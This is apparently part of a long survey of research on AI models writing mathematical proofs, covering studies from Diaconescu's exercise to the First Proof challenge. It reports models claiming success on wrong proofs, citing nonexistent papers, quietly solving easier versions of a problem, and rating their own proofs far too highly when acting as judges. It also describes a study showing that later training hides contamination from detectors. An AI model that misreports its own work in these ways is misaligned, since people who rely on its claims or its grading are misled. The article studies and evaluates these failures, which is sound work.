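Diaconescu nevertheless credited o3-mini with a valid proof of the first half of the problem. In his analysis, the first half ends once the model has a square of inclusions, and he criticises o3-mini for dealing with the rest in a couple of sentences. In his conclusions, however, he describes the first half as "the existence part", which would include showing that the square is a pullback, and o3-mini did not show that. A fairer mark would give o3-mini credit for little more than the idea of comparing factorisations along the diagonal.

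He also tried o3-mini on a second, much harder exercise from the monograph. He did not print the answer, but he reported that it was a complete hallucination with nothing to analyse.

### How much one exercise can show

Diaconescu published both answers, so anyone can check his marking. This makes his paper a useful case study of how proofs go wrong, but it is much less useful for estimating how often they do, because it analyses only one exercise.

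There was also only one grader, who had written the source textbook and knew which model had produced each answer. Such an expert spots a false definition immediately but can overlook a missing step, because they already know that the claim is true and why. A second grader with an agreed marking scheme might have asked for a proof that e is an isomorphism.

Diaconescu wrote that specific prompts and repeated trials made no significant difference, but he did not give the prompts or the number of trials. He also did not mention o3-mini's reasoning setting or whether either model could search the web. Not knowing whether they could search makes his finding about data hard to interpret, because a model that gets a definition wrong from memory has a different problem from one that reads several papers and still gets it wrong.

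He suspected that the models struggled because papers often recall the definition in running text without marking it as a definition. A simpler possibility is that the literature contains several definitions, none of them standard. Căzănescu and Roşu distinguish weak inclusion systems from inclusion systems, whose surjections must satisfy an extra condition. *Composing Hidden Information Modules over Inclusive Institutions* (Goguen and Roşu, 2004) uses a version based on unions and intersections that doesn't mention factorisation. However, none of these versions matches what Grok 3 wrote.

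Diaconescu also believed that nobody had published a solution to the exercise, but Căzănescu and Roşu had proved a more general result in 1997 and restated it in 2000. They assume that the category has all pullbacks and require only one of the two arrows in the cospan to be an inclusion. They prove that there is exactly one pullback in which the arrow opposite that inclusion is also an inclusion. When both arrows in the cospan are inclusions, unique factorisation makes the remaining arrow an inclusion, and the exercise follows. Diaconescu had himself stated a similar lemma in *Generic partiality for 3/2-institutions* (2017), and he had cited the 1997 paper several times, according to Cambridge Core's *Crossref Citations*. If a specialist can overlook a result that he has used, an author's belief that a problem is new needs to be checked with a literature search.

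A published proof could only have helped the models, so this flaw doesn't excuse their errors. It does weaken the evidence that o3-mini derived its one good idea itself, since the model could have adapted it from the earlier work.

### Later tests in category theory

A much larger test followed in December 2025, though it did not repeat Diaconescu's exercise. *LeanCat* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) collected 100 category theory problems, mostly from textbooks, and stated them in Lean. The models had to write proofs that Lean would accept. Every definition was already in place, so they did not face the difficulty that had caused Grok 3 to fail.

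Claude Opus 4.5, the best of five general models, proved 12 of the 100 theorems, with up to four attempts at each. It proved 11 of the 20 easy ones, 1 of the 40 medium ones and none of the 40 hardest. The drop is steep partly because of how Xu and colleagues defined difficulty. Half of each problem's rating was based on how well the same five models did on it in a related set-up, so problems these models failed were more likely to be placed in the hard group.

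Diaconescu had recommended that developers add a layer to check definitions and notation, and that mathematicians combine chatbots with theorem provers. Xu and colleagues tested a harness along similar lines, which searched mathlib for relevant definitions and lemmas and passed Lean's error messages back to the model for up to four rounds. With the harness, GPT-5.2 went from 7 theorems to 24. The harness changed several things at once, so the gain can't all be attributed to better access to definitions.

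A model that fails to write a proof in Lean may still be able to write it in ordinary mathematical prose. GPT-5.4, a later model, produced complete solutions to an estimated 49% of the problems in *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs that human experts grade.

### The argument from understanding

Besides finding o3-mini and Grok 3 unreliable, Diaconescu argued that a model can sometimes combine useful ideas but cannot do so by reasoning from understanding. In his view, this limit applies to any non-human system, because understanding is a feature of the human mind that "fundamentally cannot even be defined". He added that no form of AI can be expected to create the sophisticated concepts that advanced mathematics depends on. For the reasons, he referred readers to *The Emperor's New Mind* by the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose.

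Penrose's argument starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For any consistent system of axioms and rules that covers basic arithmetic and that a program can apply, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the system cannot prove. Penrose argued that a mathematician who understands the system can see that the statement is true. If some program captured everything that mathematicians can establish, they could apply Gödel's construction to that program and see the truth of a statement that it cannot prove, which is a contradiction. He concluded that mathematical understanding is not a computation.

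The usual reply is that Gödel's reasoning establishes only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional too. To conclude that the statement is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument. It is particularly hard to answer for a program complex enough to match a human mathematician, since there may be no way to tell whether such a program is consistent. Alan Turing had raised a different doubt in 1950, that nobody had shown that human minds are free of the limits that apply to machines. Penrose defended and revised his argument in a second book in 1994.

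Diaconescu's experiment would not support the conclusion even if Penrose were right. Penrose's limit concerns statements that a given system cannot prove, but the exercise has a short proof from the definitions. A program that listed every valid proof in order of length would eventually find it, so the two models' failure cannot be an example of a limit on all machines.

Without a definition of understanding, no written answer could have counted against the claim either. Even if o3-mini had written a perfect proof, Diaconescu could still have said that it had combined useful ideas without understanding them.

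A narrower, testable claim is that both models applied rules that hold for neighbouring concepts but left out the conditions that an inclusion system requires. A mathematician describes a similar pattern in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*. Every model they asked about a specialised question assumed that a familiar theory would still work in a setting where it behaves differently.

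*Objects Without Morphisms* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of error systematically by asking seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rewrite statements from one area of mathematics in the language of a more general one. For example, every vector space has a basis, but some modules, which generalise vector spaces, do not. A correct rewrite in terms of modules has to add that the scalars form a field, which the term "vector space" already implies.

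The models made the statement cover more objects than the original in 60.6% of these rewrites. They stated the necessary condition in only 21.6%. When Wang and colleagues told them to state every hypothesis they needed, the models stated the condition in 89.2%, but they also became more likely to keep it in rewrites where it was redundant.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as a missing step in how models translate between theories, and they doubt that greater capability would supply it. But the most capable model made the error least often, so greater capability may help. The researchers also found that human authors state such conditions in just 4.2% of comparable texts. Those authors were writing within one field, where the vocabulary implies the condition, so the figure doesn't measure how well people translate between theories. Testing whether humans keep track of these conditions better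 than models do would require giving mathematicians the same rewriting task.

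## Experts mark the proofs of the 2025 models

Diaconescu's experiment had one exercise and one marker. A larger test of proofs, on school-level problems, began shortly before he published it. In March 2025, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025) gave reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of their release, so that no model could have trained on the solutions.

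### Six olympiad problems

Each model attempted every problem four times, with a prompt to write a full proof and a warning that it would lose marks for skipping important steps. The four judges had all been on a national olympiad team or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them independently marked each problem out of seven points. The USAMO publishes no official solutions, so the judges checked solutions from an online forum and turned them into a marking scheme. They also practised on three problems from the year before.

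Problem 1 is to prove that, for any positive integers k and d, every digit of nᵏ in base 2n is greater than d if n is odd and large enough. The case k = 2 is easy because n² = ((n − 1)/2) × 2n + n, so the digits are (n − 1)/2 and n, which both grow with n. For example, 5² has the digits 2 and 5 in base 10, and 7² has the digits 3 and 7 in base 14. The marking scheme gave one point for a formula for the digits for any k, three for rearranging it into a usable form, two for showing that the digits are large, and one for finishing the argument. Working out a few small cases and stating a pattern would have earned almost no points, and the judges often saw models do this on the six problems.

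In the early results, only Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored above 5%. It averaged 10.3 points out of 42, or about 25%. Grok 3 averaged 2.0 points and o3-mini 0.9. Nearly all of Grok 3's points came from one attempt at Problem 1. That attempt was the only perfect answer among 168 from the seven weakest models.

Petrov and colleagues later added three newer models, which scored between 19% and 30%. These models came out after solutions were online, so having the solutions in their training data may have raised their scores. The judges marked these three, along with Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, after the main round, when the answers were no longer fully anonymous.

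For each failed answer the judges recorded the first error and put it in one of four classes:

- **Logic.** This was the most common class. Claude 3.7 proved a claim for a single index and then used it for all of them. o3-mini often called a step trivial when the whole proof depended on it.
- **Assumption.** On the geometry problem o3-mini took for granted that a point lay outside a circle, which is false.
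- **Creativity.** The model chose an approach that could not work, and it usually chose the same one on all four attempts. In a two-player game, o3-mini and most other models argued that the wrong player wins.
- **Calculation.** These errors were rare, except in the original version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model.

One answer seems to show a side effect of training on short answers. Problem 5 is to find all values of k with a certain property. The open-weight model QwQ correctly derived that every even number has it, but its reasoning then settled on a single integer, and it put only 2 in its answer box. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning that bases the reward on a boxed final answer.

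Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always claimed success. The judges noted only two exceptions, both attempts by o3 at Problem 2.

### Models as markers

Petrov and colleagues also tested three of the models as judges, giving them the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of marking. The table shows the average totals out of 42 for eight of the eleven models.

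| Model | Human judges | o3-mini as judge | o4-mini as judge | Claude 3.7 as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 | 19.3 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 | 13.2 | 21.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 21.3 | 15.9 | 23.3 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 2.0 | 18.4 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 7.1 | 18.8 |
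| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 11.1 | 17.1 |

o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as the human judges did, Claude 3.7 gave itself 12 times as many, and o4-mini twice as many. Scores that are too high across the board would still be useful if they put the models in the right order, but o3-mini's favourite was QwQ, which the humans placed near the bottom.

o4-mini was the best of the three judges, but it favoured OpenAI's models. Over all eleven models, it gave the four from OpenAI an average of 8.5 points more than the humans did, and the other seven 2.8 points more. It may have been rewarding presentation, since the human judges also found OpenAI's solutions unusually clear.

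If models could not mark proofs, researchers needed many human marks to measure models and to build better automatic graders. In 2025, INSAIT, the Bulgarian institute where several of the USAMO researchers work, released the Open Proof Corpus with ETH Zurich. INSAIT describes it as the largest public collection of model-written proofs that experts have marked for correctness.

### Olympiad gold in July 2025

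The low scores on the USAMO, a mathematics contest, did not last. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced that unreleased systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with the equivalent of 35 points out of 42. According to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, UCLA professor Lin Yang reported the same result from the public Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only prompts and a harness. Much of the ability was therefore already there, but the plain one-attempt set-up in March had not brought it out. The comparison is a little unfair to the March test, because experts rated the first five problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad well below the usual difficulty. But GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena evaluation platform.

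### Epoch's study of Grok 4

Epoch's study is mainly about Grok 4, the successor to Grok 3. xAI commissioned and paid for the study, but Epoch kept editorial control. Epoch objects to some of the charts xAI used to launch the model, partly because they include scores with Python on contests meant for pen and paper. One contest problem asks how many triples of whole numbers up to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. A short program can count them. Without Python, Grok 4 got the right answer twice in a hundred tries.

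Grok 4 was very good at long calculations by hand. On three short-answer school contests it scored 88%, slightly more than the previous best. One problem was to find the probability that the line through two random points inside a regular hexagon crosses two opposite sides. The elegant reference solution solves a similar problem for a triangle, uses that to handle a rectangle, and then builds up to the hexagon. Grok 4 instead put the hexagon on a coordinate grid and evaluated a quadruple integral. This solution is valid, and no model on MathArena had solved the problem before.

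Epoch hired two professional mathematicians, Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki, to use the model and give their impressions. Naskręcki asked it how to compute the étale cohomology of curves, an algebraic counterpart of counting the holes in a surface, and it assembled the steps from the literature. He also asked for a laborious but standard cohomology calculation on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which it eventually pieced together. He then asked for the literature on computing the group formed by the points of an elliptic curve over a field of functions. He thought the model might become his first choice for searching the literature in a research area. Panova, who works in algebraic combinatorics, said it found obscure formulas that even experts might not know. On one problem from her research, it found the right formulas but miscalculated the final answer.

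Neither Naskręcki nor Panova thought the model's proofs were good enough for research. Naskręcki found the reasoning full of gaps, even when he pressed the model to justify a conclusion. Panova noticed that it used mathematical induction whether or not induction suited the problem, and she described its style as "mastering handwaving and proofs by intimidation". Both warned that its wrong proofs looked convincing. Epoch's readers had said similar things about o3-mini's reasoning traces, but Naskręcki and Panova were giving their impressions, not marking a fixed set of problems.

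The study also contains a good example of a right answer without a valid proof. In a 2024 olympiad problem, a snail has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. If the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the start but remembers where the monster was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing, which is three. Epoch gave Grok 4 the problem ten times, and the model got the right answer several times, but always with an invalid strategy. It proposed using two attempts to find the monsters in two neighbouring columns and then weaving between them on the third. This fails if the monsters are diagonally next to each other, because there is no gap between them.

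xAI had reported that a stronger version, Grok 4 Heavy, scored 62% on the 2025 USAMO, but it had marked the answers itself. Epoch read the best attempts at the two hardest problems and found mistakes in both. In one problem, people have to share whole cupcakes so that each person gets enough of what they like. The model proved that this is possible if the cupcakes can be cut into pieces, and Epoch's reader did not see how to repair the argument.

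The judges at MathArena marked proofs by the ordinary Grok 4 without knowing which model had written them. It scored 12% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of its first drafts gave only a final answer. A prompt suggested by xAI produced longer solutions and raised the score to 21%, all of it from partial credit.

The same model scored 88% on answers and at most 21% on proofs. This gap overstates the difference between answering and proving, because the proof problems were also much harder. A fair comparison requires both an answer and a proof for each problem.

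### Small tests with one or two examiners

In *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*, Davis (2025) wrote twenty problems at school and early undergraduate level and marked the models' answers himself, without a team of judges. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, calls himself an AI sceptic and points out that he is not a mathematician. He tested three variants of ChatGPT in June 2025. The best, o4-mini with web search, scored about 83%, compared with 65% for the same model without search. The third, o3, scored somewhere between 68% and 78%.

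The score for o3 is a range because a single examiner had to decide how to grade some of its answers. One problem asked for a proof with an obvious part and an easily missed part. o3 stated the second part without proving it, but gave a correct proof when Davis asked for one. Whether this deserves credit depends on whether the test is meant to measure the model alone or the model with a helpful reader. Another proof had taken Davis three hours to find, and all three variants found a much simpler one using a theorem of Cauchy's that he didn't know. Only three of the twenty problems asked for proofs, so the scores mostly measure short answers.

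Moran Feldman and Amin Karbasi (2025) set harder problems in a field they knew well. *Gödel Test* defines the test in its title as proving conjectures that are new but easy for a person with the right training. They wrote five, which they expected a strong student to solve within a day, and tried them on GPT-5. With each problem they gave the model one or two relevant papers but not the conjectured answer.

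All five concern submodular functions, which assign a value to every set of items so that having one item never makes another more valuable. For example, a second copy of a book adds nothing to a shelf that already has the first. Finding the best set often takes too long, so researchers look for fast algorithms with a guarantee, such as always reaching at least half the best possible value.

**Problem 1** is to find a guarantee for maximising the sum of two functions, the first of which never falls when items are added. The problem uses a continuous version of submodularity. GPT-5 proved the guarantee that Feldman and Karbasi had in mind, which is 1 − 1/e (63%) of the first function's value at the optimum plus 1/e (37%) of the second's, minus a small error. It adapted the proof in the attached paper and skipped the parts that had not changed. It used one inequality without checking the condition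 it needs, but the condition does hold.

**Problem 2** allows an algorithm to break the rules slightly to get a better result. A greedy algorithm builds a permitted set by repeatedly adding the most valuable item that the rules allow, then starts again to add a second permitted set, and so on. The question is how many passes it needs to get within a fraction ε of the best value. The rules form a p-system, meaning that in any pool of items, the permitted sets that cannot be extended differ in size by a factor of at most p. If p is 1, the system is a matroid.

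Feldman and Karbasi had conjectured that log₍ₚ₊₁₎(1/ε) passes, rounded up, are enough. GPT-5 instead got ln(1/ε)/ln((p + 1)/p), also rounded up, because each pass closes at least 1/(p + 1) of the remaining gap, which leaves at most (p/(p + 1))^ℓ of the original gap after ℓ passes. To get within 1% of the best value, both formulas give 7 passes for a matroid (p = 1). For p = 2, the conjecture gives 5 and GPT-5's formula gives 12.

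Feldman and Karbasi write that GPT-5's result refuted their conjecture, but a proof that 12 passes are enough does not show that 5 are too few. A different argument does refute it. Since p is only an upper limit, every matroid is also a 99-system, so the conjecture would imply that a single pass on any matroid achieves 99% of the best value. A counterexample has two copies of one book, a and c, and a different book, b, with rules that allow c with either of the others but not a and b together. The greedy algorithm may choose a first and then add c, which gives it only one title, while b and c together would give it two. One pass therefore guarantees no more than half of the best value.

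GPT-5's proof has one wrong line, which replaces (p/(p + 1))^ℓ with the larger quantity e^(−ℓ/(p+1)) and bounds that by ε. With p = 2, ℓ = 12 passes and ε = 1%, the larger quantity is 1.8%, which exceeds ε. The original quantity is 0.8%, so deleting the unnecessary step repairs the proof.

**Problem 3** weakens submodularity by a factor γ between 0 and 1 and asks for a guarantee that depends on γ. GPT-5 found the expected guarantee, 1 − e^(−γ), but its first answer skipped so many steps that even experts would have found it hard to read. When asked for the full proof, it wrote a mostly correct one that stayed very close to the attached paper and kept an unused assumption.

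**Problem 4** requires combining the results of two papers, one on functions that are only partly monotone and one on functions that are only weakly submodular. GPT-5 first listed known results for special cases. When Feldman and Karbasi asked for a guarantee that improves smoothly with both parameters, GPT-5 produced a plausible formula that agrees with the known results in every special case, but the proof is wrong. For example, it uses the Lovász extension in a way that works for submodular functions but not for weakly submodular ones. Grok 3 and o3-mini had made the same sort of mistake with inclusion systems.

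**Problem 5** asks for an algorithm that satisfies two matroid constraints at once. GPT-5 suggested the algorithm Feldman and Karbasi had in mind, but its analysis was wrong. When they looked more closely, they realised they did not know how to analyse it either and left the problem open.

GPT-5 therefore got three nearly correct proofs out of five. Because the problems came with papers attached, this was mostly a test of adapting known proofs, and the model succeeded when one proof was enough. The failures on Problems 4 and 5 fit Feldman and Karbasi's view that it struggled to combine proofs, but two problems are not much evidence, especially when the examiners could not solve one of them either. By reading the model's proof for Problem 2, they noticed that their own conjecture, in effect the answer key, was wrong.

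### IMProofBench: an answer and a proof for the same problem

*IMProofBench* was the first of these tests to use research-level problems on a larger scale. A team led by Johannes Schmitt at ETH Zurich and Gergely Bérczi at Aarhus University published the first version in September 2025, with 39 problems from 23 mathematicians. The problems range from graduate oral exam questions to questions from the contributors' own research, including seven that were open. The team keeps most of the problems private.

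Each problem is reviewed much like a journal article. A member of the team and an outside specialist check it, and the author revises it until neither objects. The models can search the web and use Python and specialist algebra software. The problem's author then marks the proofs from 0 (no progress) to 3 (a complete solution), without knowing which model wrote each one. The blinding is imperfect, because authors could try out their draft problems on GPT-5 and might later recognise its approach.

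Most problems also come with a few short questions that a program can mark. One problem is about stable graphs, which are networks of points and edges that geometers use to describe how curves can degenerate. Each point has a whole-number label, and a graph's genus is the sum of these labels plus the number of independent loops. The main task is to find a formula for the number of stable graphs with genus g and exactly three edges. The formula must be closed, meaning it can't contain a sum that gets longer as g grows. The short questions are how many such graphs there are when g is 3, 8 and 10,000.

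GPT-5 computed some values, argued that the formula must be a cubic polynomial whose coefficients depend on the remainder when g is divided by 6, and fitted it to the data. It also identified genus 2 as an exception, where the formula gives 3 instead of the correct 2. It received full marks. Grok 4 received 2 out of 3 for a brief sketch with a formula that still contained a long sum. A computer can evaluate such a sum for any particular g, so a model can answer the short questions without finishing the formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly computed the numbers for genus 2, 3 and 4 and concluded that the formula was quadratic, which doesn't follow, because some polynomial of degree at most two passes through any three values. It still got credit for the short question about genus 3.

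Over the whole benchmark, Grok 4 had the best final answers and GPT-5 the best proofs:

| Model | Final answers correct | Complete proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 52% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 42% | 22% |

The team does not say why the order changes, but its description of Grok 4 suggests a reason. The model used almost three times as many reasoning tokens as the others and often downloaded whole research papers, so it had a good chance of finding the right answer. But it often submitted only the answer, as it had on the olympiad, despite repeated instructions to write a proof. The graders could not see its reasoning, so they could give little credit for it.

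Chance is another possible explanation. Grok 4 gave correct final answers to 16 of 31 problems and GPT-5 to 13, while GPT-5 led in complete proofs by about one problem. On a different set of problems, the order could easily have been the same in both columns.

The drop from the first column to the second is much firmer evidence, because it is large for both models and this time the answers and proofs are for the same problems. Part of the drop occurs simply because the short questions often ask about special cases that are easier than the general one. Even so, the two kinds of score were only loosely correlated (0.45), so a model's answers on a problem accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in its proof marks.

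The graders found that nearly half of the solutions showed a basic misunderstanding of a concept, and half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions cited facts or results that did not exist. A typical bad proof had just one false step, which made the problem much easier and was often presented as a "well-known result". Sometimes several models took the same false shortcut, so a user who checked one model against another would have been falsely reassured. No model solved any of the seven open problems, and the models almost never reported being stuck.

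GPT-5 had better results too. It made some progress on 83% of the problems, and the graders saw creative ideas in almost half of its solutions. The models used a correct and fairly basic method that one grader had not known.

### IMProofBench in late 2026

For a later version of the paper, several mathematicians independently graded answers to 18 of the problems to test how much the marks depend on the marker. They agreed on the exact mark in 56% of comparisons and came within one point in 90%. They nearly always agreed on whether the final result was correct, but only two-thirds of the time on whether the logic was faulty. Some of the disagreement arose because the second marker didn't know that a theorem the model cited really exists. The mathematicians who wrote the problems are less likely to make this mistake, but a one-problem lead, like GPT-5's over Grok 4, is well within the margin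 of error.

GPT-5.4, now an old model, has the best score in that version, an estimated 49% for complete proofs. This is more than double GPT-5's score in September 2025. GPT-5.4 also earned 84% of the available points on the short questions, so final answers remain much easier to get right than complete proofs.

GPT-5 had solved none of the seven open problems in the first version. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* describes another open problem that, according to Schmitt, the model solved without human input. Its proof used techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry instead of the usual ones.

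The team still accepts new problems and hopes to reach 150 to 300. Most of the problems are in algebraic geometry, the organisers' own field, so scores are a weaker measure of ability in other areas. Authors can now test draft problems on GPT-5.5. The team has also built its own harness, ProofCouncil, which got the best result of the systems in First Proof's second batch in June 2026, according to Scientific American.

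## Setting unseen problems: First Proof's first batch, February 2026

To keep models from seeing the problems in advance, the proof tests of 2025 either kept them private, as IMProofBench did, or used them within hours of their release, as Petrov and colleagues did with the USAMO. On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians instead published ten problems they had solved in their own research, kept the proofs encrypted for eight days, and invited anyone to try any AI system on the problems during that time. They called the experiment First Proof, after the first rise of bread dough.

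### How a problem gets spoiled

A model may have trained on a published problem's solution, or it may find it online. Rewording the problem gives little protection. Kolda, an applied mathematician and one of the eleven, writes in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that models can often use a solution even if it has different terminology or they have to piece it together from several sources.

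To check whether current models can already solve an unpublished problem, its author has to send it to the companies that run them, which can leak the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues turned off the setting that lets companies train on chats, but Google still kept the text for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. As they read the terms of service, OpenAI could keep a chat for longer after removing the user's identity, and Google could keep one for up to three years if a human reviewer had read it. This reveals less than publishing a proof would, because the company receives only the question and its own model's attempts. For their second batch, the organizers used a service that retained nothing.

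The solution to a new problem may also follow from an old paper that the problem's author has forgotten or never read, as happened to Diaconescu. Testing the problem on a model with web search can reveal such a paper but can also miss it.

Open problems have no known solutions that could leak, but graders also have no proof to compare answers with, and most answers are wrong. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind project on open Erdős problems in which only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions were "meaningfully correct", so graders judged about fifteen solutions for every good one.

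### Private sets, fresh contests and new papers

Private sets such as FrontierMath prevent models from training on published solutions, but outsiders can't repeat the tests or look for errors in the problems. They also have to trust everyone who has access, which in FrontierMath's case included OpenAI. Testing models on a new contest's problems avoids the secrecy, but works only until people post solutions. Contests also supply just a few problems a year, and they aren't research problems.

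For *RealMath*, Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025) instead built a program that continually draws questions from new papers. It extracts the theorems from each paper, and a model picks out those with a single exact answer and turns them into questions. One run started with about 4,000 papers from 2022 and found 14,747 theorems. The model accepted only 407, fewer than 3%, because the method excludes inequalities, existence statements and anything else without a unique answer. Removing questions with obvious answers left 280. For the main set, the researchers read every question and threw out about 6%, leaving 633. The program can add more than 70 a month.

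The model under test gets the text of the paper up to the theorem. One question asks for the number of triangles in a Peisert graph, a highly symmetric network with q points, where q is a certain kind of prime power. The answer is q(q − 1)(q − 5)/48. Each point has (q − 1)/2 neighbours, and two neighbouring points have (q − 5)/4 neighbours in common. There are therefore q(q − 1)/4 edges, each in (q − 5)/4 triangles. Multiplying these and dividing by 3, because every triangle has three edges, gives the answer. A model that can reproduce the two standard facts about neighbours therefore needs only a line of arithmetic to answer this question from a recent research paper.

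OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the questions from mathematics papers, with 49%, and Grok 3 scored 30%. Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions by how well older models did on them, and o3 correctly answered 97.5% of the easy ones but 28% of the hard ones. On a smaller set from computer science papers, o4-mini scored 42% with the paper's text and 22% without it. Some questions apparently use notation so conventional that a model can guess what it means.

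To check for contamination, Zhang and colleagues compared three older models' scores on papers from before and after their training data ended. A model that had memorized results should do worse on the newer papers, but all three did better. The researchers suggest that the models had trained on a lot of mathematics from shortly before their cutoff dates, so they knew current research topics better than those of 2022. This result is reassuring about memorized answers, but the explanation means that a new paper can still be close to what a model has seen.

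RealMath has other limits. Part of the main set dates from 2022, so the headline scores include results on papers the models could have trained on. The source papers are public, so a model with web search could look up the theorem. Above all, RealMath checks answers rather than proofs, and it leaves out theorems whose difficulty is entirely in the proof.

### Looking for contamination afterwards

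Test-makers would have less need to keep their questions secret if they could tell when a model had trained on them. Several methods are designed to detect this, mostly by checking whether the model assigns higher probability to the test questions than to comparable new ones. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these methods on models they had deliberately trained on test questions.

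They took half the questions from each of six benchmarks and trained a small open-weight model from the Qwen family on them, together with worked answers from a stronger model. Its average score was 47%, compared with 38% after the same training without the benchmark questions. The best detector scored a contaminated question higher than an unseen one 89% of the time, compared with about 73% for several simpler detectors and 50% for guessing. However, the best detector needs access to data like the model's training data.

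Developers of reasoning models usually follow this kind of training with reinforcement learning. When Wang and colleagues did this with only clean questions, the detectors became less accurate, and accuracy fell further with more training. The model still scored five points more than a clean model given the same reinforcement learning, so it had not forgotten the questions. The researchers trace the effect to a common part of the training algorithm that reweights the model's answers and limits how much each update can change the model. A simpler method hid the evidence only when they added this part.

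They also contaminated a finished reasoning model as the last step of its training. Its scores rose a lot, but nearly all the detectors did little better than guessing. The model had also become more confident on similar unseen questions, so the detectors had hardly any difference to pick up.

The main experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may behave differently. But outsiders usually can't get the word probabilities that many detectors need from a commercial model. Even a perfect detector of memorized questions wouldn't find a 20-year-old paper with a closely related theorem. Wang and colleagues give test-makers a good reason to prevent contamination rather than rely on detecting it later.

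### Ten lemmas from work in progress

The First Proof team planned its test at a meeting in Berkeley in December 2025. The team had no funding, and none of its members worked for or advised an AI company during the project. Over a few weeks, they tried about twenty questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1 Pro and later GPT-5.2 Pro. They chose ten, at most one from each member. A question could be chosen only if a model could restate it correctly from a one-page statement and the tests had not turned up an existing answer that the team didn't know about.

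The team limited the human proofs to roughly five pages to make the problems more manageable for the models of the time. Most of the ten problems are lemmas from longer works whose main results the team thought no current system could prove.

Spielman's question about networks is one of the easiest to state. If every point in a network is given a number, each connection contributes the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends. A set of points is ε-light if, whatever the numbers, the connections inside the set contribute at most a fraction ε of the network's total. Spielman asked whether there is a constant c greater than zero such that, for every ε between 0 and 1, every network with n points has an ε-light set of at least cεn points.

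A simple example shows that c can't be more than 1/2. Suppose the network consists of separate pairs of connected points. If a set contains both points of a pair, we can assign those two points different numbers and every other point 0, so the connection between the two contributes the whole total. An ε-light set with ε below 1 can therefore contain at most one point from each pair, or n/2 points, and letting ε approach 1 gives c ≤ 1/2. The hard part is to prove that some positive constant works for every network, or that none does.

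### What two public models could do

On 4 and 5 February, just before the release, the team gave the questions to GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think using two prompts, one of which included an instruction not to search the web. The models wrote confident proofs for nearly every problem but produced correct ones only for Problems 9 and 10. On Spielman's question, GPT-5.2 Pro wrote that it had no answer and gave the upper bound of 1/2. Gemini presented as a proof an argument that became vague at the hard part.

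On two problems, the models solved an easier version of the question. Nelson had asked for a single function that works for every representation in a certain family, but in some attempts the model chose a different function for each one. This easier version has a well-known solution, and sometimes the model noted that it had proved only a weaker result. Williams had asked for a random process that settles into a given probability distribution, and had ruled out using the formula for the distribution to define the process. Some attempts did so anyway with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that works for any distribution. Others replaced her polynomials with simpler ones that have a published solution.

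Other proofs contained false statements that looked like standard facts. Abouzaid's problem is about smoothing a surface made of flat faces. One answer smoothed the corners first and then the edges, claiming that the regions around the corners and edges could be kept apart, which is impossible because every edge ends at a corner. Abouzaid and colleagues say that the two best answers to this problem could be repaired with a lot of calculation. The best answers to Blumberg's problem had essentially the right theorem but gaps in the proof, and in one run the model attributed the result to a paper that does not exist.

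Hairer's problem was contaminated because he had already posted a short sketch of the proof on his website. GPT-5.2 Pro found the sketch and cited it as a detailed proof, without filling in the missing steps. Other answers started from a false claim about the probability distribution in the question and reasoned validly from it to a wrong conclusion.

The two problems that the models solved also closely resembled published results. Kileel's Problem 9 extends a theorem he published with two co-authors in 2024. The best answer came from a run with the prompt against searching, and its proof differed from Kileel's. The model therefore did not simply copy his proof, though the earlier paper may have been in its training data.

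For Problem 10, Kolda asked for a fast way to solve a large system of equations, and the models found a faster one than hers. The two models' answers were so alike that Kolda became suspicious, and after some searching she found the main idea in a 2016 paper that neither model had cited. In the comments that Abouzaid and colleagues published with the solutions, she wrote that she planned to borrow parts of the AI solution and hoped to credit the ideas better.

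### The entries

The public had about a week to do better. In *A First Proof Sprint* (2026), one person directed two copies of Claude and OpenAI's Codex over roughly 48 hours. They began with Problem 10 as a warm-up and had an answer within half an hour. Other groups built systems in which several models checked each other's work. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, these efforts together solved just one problem beyond the two that the team had already seen public models solve.

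OpenAI and Google DeepMind did much better with systems unavailable to the public. The table shows OpenAI's own assessment from 20 February and the majority verdict of the experts Google DeepMind consulted about its agent, Aletheia.

| Problem | Author and subject | Public models in the team's tests | OpenAI | Aletheia, better of two versions |
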